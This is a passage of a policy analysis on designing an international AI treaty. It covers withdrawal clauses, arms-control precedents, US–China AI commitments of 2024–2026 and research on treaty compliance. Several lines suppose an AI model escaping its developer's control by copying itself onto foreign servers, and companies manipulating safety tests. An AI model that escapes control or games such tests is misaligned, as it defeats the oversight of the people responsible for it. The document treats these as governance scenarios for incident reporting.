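| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties define the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

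Progress in safety is the only option rated highly for accuracy, but nobody knows how to measure it. A council of experts could decide, though governments may weigh unemployment against human extinction differently than the council does. The parties could instead require a technical result, such as a capable model that paid testers cannot trick into giving harmful answers. Counting incidents is easier, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately, and a period with few incidents under the limits would be weak evidence about the danger without them.

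Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits immediately and defining the exit conditions later. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society, which the parties would have to approve. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the meantime, any party could withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

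This plan depends heavily on what happens after five years without agreement. If an extension needs every party's consent, a government that wants to race can refuse it without giving notice or citing an emergency. The cap would also have loosened by then without anyone deciding to loosen it. If training efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after five years, permit models that take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Finke acknowledges that better algorithms and data would let AI keep improving under a cap, but does not adjust the cap for this.

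### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the notice period on the threat from a country that never signed the treaty. In this scenario, the country is far behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The parties need to be free of their limits before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in around four. If the notice period is longer than the construction time, the parties could still be bound while the outsider trains its model.

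Four months falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so nearly three-quarters require more. The calculation shows how quickly a state might need to leave because of an outsider, but not how much warning the other parties need when the departing state is itself the threat. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

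### Three arms control exits

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw, arguing that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. *The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* (2002) records opponents' fears that leaving would start another arms race. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

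The immediate damage was limited. The two presidents had signed a new treaty on warhead numbers that May, and the United States did not install its first long-range interceptors in Alaska until 2004. But in 2018 President Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and blamed the withdrawal for them. Russia had time to respond because missile defences took years to build, whereas an AI developer with its chips already in place could start training the day its government left the treaty.

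The INF Treaty on ground-launched missiles ended in 2019 after a long dispute over cheating. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, so they could not settle the dispute. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2024) attributes the American withdrawal to the Russian violation, but the United States also complained that China, which was not a party, was free to build such missiles.

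The United States gave six months' notice on 2 February 2019 that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. It could respond this quickly because it had begun research on such weapons in 2017, which the treaty allowed. According to Washington, Russia had already gained an advantage by deploying several battalions of its own missile in violation of the treaty before the United States withdrew.

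North Korea used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice to escape scrutiny. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 after the IAEA caught it concealing plutonium work, according to Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. It blamed an American–South Korean military exercise and accused inspectors of bias. Bunn and Timerbaev note that it did not offer the IAEA any inspections during the notice period. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, after American officials had confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, it revived the 1993 notice and said only one day remained.

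Many parties to the treaty never accepted North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States still considers the country in violation of the treaty. The legal dispute did not stop the weapons programme. The Security Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

Iran may be the next state to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Tehran in October as undecided while the United States continued its war against Iran. In November an Iranian lawmaker said that parliament had registered withdrawal bills and was willing to pass them, the Russian magazine *Profil* reported. ESIL observes that leaving looks more attractive to a state that sees few benefits in staying.

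### Leaving with a head start

A four-month notice period would reassure a government at signing, but a rival could exploit it. Suppose the rival quietly builds a gigawatt-scale data centre, prepares its code and data, and only then gives notice. If the treaty limits training runs but not construction, the rival has broken no rule. If the government starts building when the notice arrives and needs twelve months, it will be ready eight months after the rival is free to train. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If the rival's AI kept up that pace for eight months while the government's stood still, it could handle tasks nearly five times as long. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on the breakout time, which nobody knows.

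The United States and China already have large data centres, so each would mainly need its obligations to end at the same time as the other's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, one country's notice ended the treaty for all. Such a rule takes away no sovereignty, but it turns a single departure into a general race. If the training limits were in an optional protocol, the parties could at least stay in the wider convention and keep negotiating there.

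Other remedies restrict the leaving state more.

| Remedy | Cost in sovereignty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | The state stays bound for months after its government has changed its mind | An outsider may catch up while the parties wait |
| Monitoring throughout the notice period | Rivals keep their access just as the state prepares to compete with them | The state can shut the inspectors out |
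| Return of chips or other benefits | The state loses machines on its own territory | Nobody can take back knowledge or copied models |
| A fixed term with renewal | Little once the term ends, but a great deal before then if nobody may leave early | Developers can prepare for a known date |
| Limits that loosen on agreed evidence | The state shares the decision with whoever judges the evidence | Experts may disagree, and companies may manipulate the tests |

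A longer notice period gives both the remaining states and the leaving state more time to prepare. The naval treaty required two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, when its navy was already studying designs for the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and construction began in November 1937. The twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft is therefore useful mainly if inspectors can see what the leaving state is doing during that time.

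North Korea's behaviour in 1993 suggests how to make that monitoring harder to refuse. The treaty could release the other parties from their limits as soon as a state that has given notice excludes inspectors. That state would then lose the head start it was trying to hide. Duties can also continue after a state has left. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws, and IISD (2024), a research institute on sustainable development, warns that investors can still take departing governments to arbitration. An AI treaty could extend monitoring in the same way, but without a comparable tribunal, the other parties would have to enforce it.

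American nuclear trade agreements offer a precedent for taking back benefits. They let the United States demand the return of its equipment and material if a buyer without nuclear weapons tests a bomb or ends its international safeguards. A buyer of AI chips could agree in advance to similar terms. A supplier would struggle to remove 30,000 chips from an unwilling country, but it could more easily withdraw access if the chips ran on renewable licences or the buyer rented computing time abroad. The United States would lose little under such a rule, because it designs the chips itself.

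A fixed term spares governments an indefinite commitment, but it can end a treaty that nobody has chosen to leave. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years. That extension ran out in February 2026, ending the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, as the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026) notes. An AI treaty could instead continue unless a party objected, which would make that party take public responsibility for ending it.

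A government that expects safe AI to bring great wealth has less reason to leave a treaty whose limits loosen on agreed evidence, because the treaty already gives it a route to that wealth. But this won't persuade any government to stay if the parties put off defining when the limits loosen and then fail to agree.

The strongest combination would set the normal notice period at twelve months, with full monitoring throughout and all parties released on the same day. Finke's four-month period would apply only when an outsider reached a specified threshold, such as building a data centre large enough for a training run at the limit, which satellites could often confirm. Governments would give up the right to decide alone what counts as an emergency. Arms control treaties have usually left them that right, and Washington and Moscow have both valued it highly.

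## What have the United States and China accepted so far?

The United States and China have not signed a binding AI agreement with each other, but since 2024 their leaders have made each other a few promises about the technology. These promises are useful evidence of how little sovereignty two rivals will give up, though the two governments' accounts of them don't always match.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

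In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in nearly the same words in their public summaries of the meeting. Their officials had held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva that May, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

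The promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons required little of either side. No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022. The promise covers only that decision, so each side remains free to put AI into the systems that warn of an attack. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false alarm from such a system would still formally be in control. The two governments also cannot check how each other's nuclear command works, and neither offered to show it.

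The Geneva talks then lapsed. Fudan University notes that the second round never made it onto the agenda after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This is an easy subject for rivals because neither government would have to limit itself.

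The White House's official list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. The official commitment came from China's foreign ministry, which said four days after the visit that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI".

### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi's return visit in late September, Bessent said the two sides had already agreed on an "incident line" for AI emergencies, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). But on the day of the talks, Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control",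 which The Business Times interpreted as some openness to setting boundaries in *'Under human control'* (2026).

Some American companies had already gone further than either government. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a precautionary slowdown that month and that OpenAI had also scaled back its development. Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A matching Chinese limit would have eased that worry, but the summit set no limits on either country.

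It did produce two smaller results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two items. This is the closest match between the two sides' accounts in 2026.

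The American and Chinese accounts differ on one term. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump thinks makes the technology sound fake. Xinhua kept writing "AI". The difference could matter in a binding text, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A government that wanted to hide an accident could then say that the system involved was not a superintelligence and so was not covered.

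### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened restrictions on advanced chips. In May, Fudan University had described chip sales as the most easily verified test of whether each side was sincere about AI talks.

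After the meeting, Bessent announced the most ambitious promise so far. He told CNBC that the two presidents had an understanding that humans must always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The Chinese account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own appeal. It reports no agreement about military decisions and does not mention the incident channel or the exchange of testing practice. Trump and Xi also issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that day. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S.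 Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a promise of dialogue on nuclear risks but nothing on AI.

Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it extends the promise he made to Biden. But the United States would find it hard to accuse China of breaking a commitment that China has not publicly confirmed.

Bessent's words also describe two different rules. If a general orders an offensive and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, that would break a rule that humans take part in "any" military decision, but might satisfy one that covers only the launch of major operations. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

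Some reports also said the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. He said that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good, but that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. So the phrase describes a shared interest, but no rule has been agreed yet.

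| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | Agreed | Agreed, in nearly the same words |
| AI dialogue (Beijing, May 2026) | Bessent announced talks; the White House list omits AI | The foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to it |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Agreed | Agreed, but under the name "AI" |
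| Exchange of testing practice (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent expected it beforehand | Absent from Xinhua's report |
| Humans in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |
| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen) | Trump was in favour but gave no definition | Absent from Xinhua's report |

### What would happen after an alert?

The incident channel is the most practical of these promises, and both governments have confirmed it. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other.

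Neither government has published anything on whether China must call the United States, or how soon, if a Chinese company's model copies itself onto servers in other countries. It is also unclear who would answer the call, whether that person would understand the technical details, and whether China would then have to shut the model down or help find the copies. The United States has not promised to keep what China tells it confidential, or not to use it against Chinese companies.

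Without such rules, a government has good reasons to stay silent. Alerting the other side reveals how capable its models are and how badly its developers protect them, and may invite blame or new export controls. Governments are therefore most likely to call about incidents that the other side would discover anyway.

The two countries have had trouble with emergency calls before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to the US defence secretary. Both governments seem to recognize the problem, because in September they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

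The United States and the Soviet Union wrote clearer rules for nuclear accidents. Under an agreement of September 1971, each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The weapon's owner also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. An AI version could require each state to alert the other within, for example, 24 hours if a model escaped its developer's control or thieves copied its weights. Each state would give up some secrecy, but no foreign inspector would have to enter the country.

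### How the promises score

People often compare the AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The table compares the AI promises with that hotline and with the INF Treaty on missiles, which came much later and required far more.

| | US–China promises on AI | Hotline memorandum, 1963 | INF Treaty, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Talks, alerts and some military decisions; no limit on developing AI | Emergency messages | All ground-launched missiles in a range band |
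| Obligation | Political promises, with different wording on each side | Signed text with a technical annex | Ratified treaty |
| Verification | None | Each side could test the line itself | Data exchange, satellites and inspections |
| Enforcement | None, apart from lost goodwill | None | Retaliation or withdrawal |
| Exit | At any time, without notice | No exit clause | Six months' notice |

The AI promises score close to zero on obligation, verification and enforcement. Their scope is wider than the hotline's but leaves out training runs, data centres and research, so both countries could keep every promise and still build AI as fast as they liked. The promises therefore limit sovereignty very little. Only the military understanding would meaningfully restrict what either country can do, and an outsider could rarely tell whether a human had taken part in a decision.

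An international court also looks unlikely to provide stronger enforcement. In their declaration with Putin, Trump and Xi called state consent a principle of "paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction.

Even the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precisely defined than the AI channel. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader. Eight months later, the two governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable's route, a backup radio link and the number of teleprinters each side would supply. It also required each government to keep its end working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its leader.

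### A first step, or only talk?

Some analysts think regular contact is worth having even without rules. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describe the September summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, but argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Officials who already know one another may be quicker to believe that an incident was accidental.

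Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is more doubtful about joint restraint. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent's comments support her view. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

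The hotline's history partly supports both views. The line was useful in the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when Washington used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship. But it did not slow the arms race. The Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

The United States and the Soviet Union took 25 years to go from a hotline to inspecting each other's missile bases. They signed the hotline memorandum in 1963, agreed to report accidents in 1971, and first limited long-range missiles in 1972, relying on satellites to check compliance. They first inspected each other's bases in July 1988, under the INF Treaty.

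If the United States and China followed that schedule from September 2026, they would agree on a duty to report AI accidents at the end of 2034 and on limits in 2035, and inspections would start in 2051. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need about 5 × 10²¹ by 2035, which a single chip could do in five months at the speed assumed earlier. The trend is not reliable over so long a period, but even a much slower one would leave inspectors with very little to find.

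AI talks need not follow the nuclear schedule, though. Much of the nuclear delay came from Soviet leaders who regarded inspection as spying. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the two sides signed a treaty with inspections within three years. The hotline took only eight months because the missile crisis had frightened both governments. AI talks could also speed up if leaders became frightened enough, but the talks have started slowly. China and the United States held their first round in 2024, agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue, and agreed in September to establish one.

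Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the trade truce appear to have been left for that meeting. If they also published a common list of the AI incidents each side must report, with a reporting deadline, they would get about as far in three months as Washington and Moscow did in eight years.

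## Do agreements with low sovereignty costs change what states do?

The United States and China will find their promises on AI easy to keep because the promises require little change from either country. Political scientists have argued since the early 1990s about what this kind of compliance is worth. The managerial school holds that governments usually mean to keep their treaties, and that those that fall short need help more than threats. The enforcement school replies that governments keep most treaties because most treaties require little of them, and that demanding ones need penalties. An AI agreement with weak enforcement could still restrain its parties if the managerial school is right, but would mostly list things they already planned to do if the enforcement school is.

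### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes (1993) made the best-known case for the managerial view in *On Compliance*. They assume that states tend to comply, and doubt that anyone could measure how often. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey and Jordan but invaded Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to score that record. They give three reasons why their assumption is plausible. Officials have too little time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the existing rule unless something has clearly changed. Governments bargain for years over a treaty, so the final text already reflects much of what they want. And most officials feel that they ought to obey a binding rule.

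Chayes and Chayes think most failures to comply with treaties come from vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large social changes take. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half of its parties had fully reported their CFC use. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help, so punishing them would have achieved little.

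A treaty can also survive some deliberate violations. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and pointed it across Siberia. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes explain that American leaders could tolerate the violation because it did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a national missile defence. But the United States did not rely on persuasion alone. It also pressed the Soviet Union by making progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the radar dispute.

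### Easy treaties and easy music

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that has cut its rehearsals but may still play few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A compliance rate therefore means little unless one also knows the treaty's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they do.

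Selection can make an agreement look effective when it has changed nothing. Suppose forty countries sign a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and none of them has a company that could afford one. All forty will comply, but the treaty will not have prevented any training runs. A researcher who compares them with the countries that refused to sign will find that the signatories train far fewer large models, and may wrongly credit the treaty.

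Economists and political scientists who try to correct for selection do not always agree on the result. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that members that had accepted it imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that most of the difference came from which countries chose to accept it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that had looked similar before some of them accepted the duty, and still found an effect. So selection can make a treaty look much more effective than it is, even when the treaty has some effect.

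Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries with tariffs of 100% to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. The more the countries agree to cut their tariffs, the more each can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the treaty's benefits. If a payoff in the next period is worth 95% of one today, a 5% cut holds as long as a cheater loses the other side's cooperation for two periods. Even the threat of permanently losing cooperation can support a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but in any model of this type, the available punishment limits how much the parties can ask of each other.

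Arms control offers some support. According to Downs and colleagues, the first US–Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. Its successor would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, close to what both militaries had planned. Trade followed the same pattern in the 1990s, when governments accepted more demanding rules and made it easier for the World Trade Organization to authorize retaliation. In one group of environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and enforcement is 0.74. Governments evidently wanted more enforcement when they had more to lose, though this does not prove that enforcement made the deeper agreements possible.

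The INF and START treaties are hard for this theory to explain because they required deep cuts with no formal penalties, though the two sides could still rely on reciprocity. Downs and colleagues answer that Soviet politics were changing so much that the Soviet Union's earlier weapons plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This doubt is reasonable, and it weakens the most encouraging precedent for a light AI agreement.

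Some violations are also hard to blame on confusion or incapacity. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States to convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but both weighed closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution is clearly worded and gave its parties enough time to comply, yet states with greater political capacity did not comply any better.

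Both schools cite the treaties on oil pollution from ships. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers released between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which made much of the discharge unnecessary. Compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school points out that an inspector can easily see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule probably worked because violations were easy to see and detention was expensive, and each state could apply it in its own ports. For AI, this favours rules about chips and data centres over rules about how a model behaves.

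The enforcement school accepts enforcement without an international authority. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement may be decentralised, with some of the parties acting on their own. Their argument therefore counts against agreements without penalties, but not against those that leave penalties to states.

### Which treaties work?

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarizes a much broader test that they and their colleagues published in 2022. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties with more than two parties. Of these, 82 studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically. The team put the results on a common scale, compared six policy fields, and examined four ways of holding states to account: transparency, oversight, complaint procedures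 and enforcement. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The table shows how often treaties in each group had an enforcement mechanism, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Field | Average effect | Treaties with enforcement |
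|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | As intended | 9 of 20 |
| Environment | No clear effect | 2 of 5 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | No clear effect | 0 of 28 |

Some treaties may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them.

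Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four mechanisms that seemed to make treaties more effective. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without it. The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because only two of the 33 treaties outside trade and finance had an enforcement mechanism, and both were environmental. Trade treaties worked with or without one, as Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. An average effect near zero also doesn't prove that every treaty in a field failed, since researchers have studied many of them too little to tell.

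The review also found larger effects soon after states signed a treaty than after it became legally binding. Poirier and Hoffman think the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may influence states more than the law does. This is more encouraging for light agreements, which governments can sign quickly. But selection could produce the same pattern if governments sign after they have already decided to change course.

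### Do demanding treaties lose members?

A treaty that changes behaviour may attract fewer parties, so its designers may have to choose between depth and participation. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, using more than 200 environmental treaties open to any country. They split depth into several features and examined how each affected the number of countries that ratified.

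Specific obligations reduced ratification, as most theories predict. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on ratification, while dispute settlement and financial or technical assistance increased it. Governments therefore seemed to object more to specific obligations than to monitoring. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't always have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join. They acknowledge, however, that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty, and their data cannot show which countries would have joined one.

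*The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (Spilker and Koubi 2016) used much of the same data and had two of the same researchers. It followed the decisions of about 160 countries on 220 treaties from 1950 to 2000, this time combining precise obligations, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement into a single measure of how "hard" a treaty was. Countries were less likely to ratify hard treaties. The two results are compatible if precise obligations put countries off and the other features matter less, but the disagreement shows that findings depend heavily on how researchers measure depth. The 2016 study also found that countries were less likely to ratify if their constitutions required a legislative supermajority, as the American one does.

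Neither study measured whether countries changed their behaviour after ratifying. Environmental treaties also rarely threaten military secrets, so a government that accepts monitoring of its sulphur emissions may still refuse monitoring of a data centre that trains models for its army.

Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the conflict between depth and participation arises only if all parties must adopt the same policy. Suppose three states are willing to cut their emissions by 50, 30 and 10 tonnes. If everyone must accept the same cut, a treaty between the first two can require 30 tonnes each, or 60 in total. Admitting the third state lowers the cut to 10 tonnes each and the total to 30. If each state can have its own target, all three can join and the total is 90.

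Gilligan's solution suits emissions because every tonne counts equally, wherever a country cuts it. It would also suit part of an AI treaty. Kenya could promise to report large purchases of chips while the United States and China accepted limits on training. But different limits would not work for the two leading powers. If China capped training at 10²⁵ FLOP and the United States at 10²⁷, China's restraint would not prevent an American model from escaping control, and China would soon want the higher limit too.

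### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how badly a treaty can fail when it has a clear rule and no way to check compliance. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the most powerful states have vetoes. The treaty required very little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969.

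The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected a leak but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

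The managerial school has no good explanation for this case, because the ban was clear and the Soviet government needed no special capacity to obey it. Former Soviet scientists have said they believed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States could not show them otherwise.

From 1995 governments tried to repair the convention by negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare important laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater but would expose defence research and drug companies' secrets. They had a point, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a violator could clean it before inspectors arrived. But routine visits would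 have made it riskier to hide a programme as large as Biopreparat, which needed many sites and employees.

In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to consider verification and other reforms, hoping it would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. As of 2026, the convention still has no verification system. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that states could read the existing treaty as already requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so they would not need a new one, but that agreement on new or broader duties is likely to be difficult in today's political climate.

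### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris climate agreement openly requires little of states. Each state sets its own emissions target. It has a legal duty to submit a new target every five years and report on its progress, but no legal duty to meet the target. Governments hoped that regular comparison would shame states into setting stronger targets.

Expected emissions have fallen since states adopted the agreement. At the time, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected existing policies to raise global emissions by 16% by 2030. By 2023 it expected a rise of 3%. In 2025 it projected that the planet would warm by about 2.8°C this century under current policies, or by 2.3–2.5°C if states met all their targets. Ten years earlier, projections were 3–3.5°C. The agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C.

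Nobody knows how much of this improvement is due to the Paris Agreement. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper during the same period, and many governments would have used them anyway. The agreement may have sped up their adoption by persuading companies that climate policy would continue. But states that write their own targets can promise what they already intend to do, so meeting a target is weak evidence that the agreement changed anything. Many states also missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. By the end of September, only 60 parties, which produce 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced them.

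The Paris Agreement's low sovereignty cost did not keep the United States in it. The country left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. President Trump could have stayed and set a weaker target, since no court or agency could have stopped him. No other party left during the first American absence, and the agreement survived. UNEP estimated that the second withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to the warming expected under states' targets. Climate policy can continue after such a loss because other countries' cuts still help. An AI agreement would be weakened much more if the country with about 75% of the leading computing power withdrew.

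### How much of this applies to AI?

The poor results of human rights treaties probably apply least to AI. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements rest on an exchange of benefits, which a state can lose by breaking the agreement. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, because a government gains nothing directly when another treats its own citizens better. Limits on dangerous AI would be closest to disarmament, where every party has an interest in whether the others comply, so independent inspection is important. The finding that transparency and oversight made no difference may therefore not apply to AI, since a rival that learns of a violation has a strong motive to respond.

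The good results of trade treaties may not carry over to AI agreements either, since a country can reverse an illegal tariff but would still have a forbidden model after training it.

Having only a few important states should help. Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer than about five countries seemed to have more effect than those with hundreds. But his team left out treaties between only two countries, such as the American-Soviet missile agreements. It also counted only penalties that a legal authority could impose, so the review cannot show how well states enforce agreements themselves. The review therefore provides very little evidence about the kind of treaty that Washington and Beijing would be most likely to sign.

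Average compliance is also the wrong measure if a single violation could cause disaster. Suppose each state able to train a dangerous model has a 95% chance of complying in any year, independently of the others. With two such states, the chance that both comply for five years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With ten, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. A compliance rate that would be excellent for an environmental treaty could be far too low here, and the risk grows as cheaper training lets more states build such models. Chayes and Chayes themselves expect states to demand stricter compliance where they rely heavily on one another. The United States could tolerate the Krasnoyarsk radar for years because one radar in a prohibited location did not change the balance of power.

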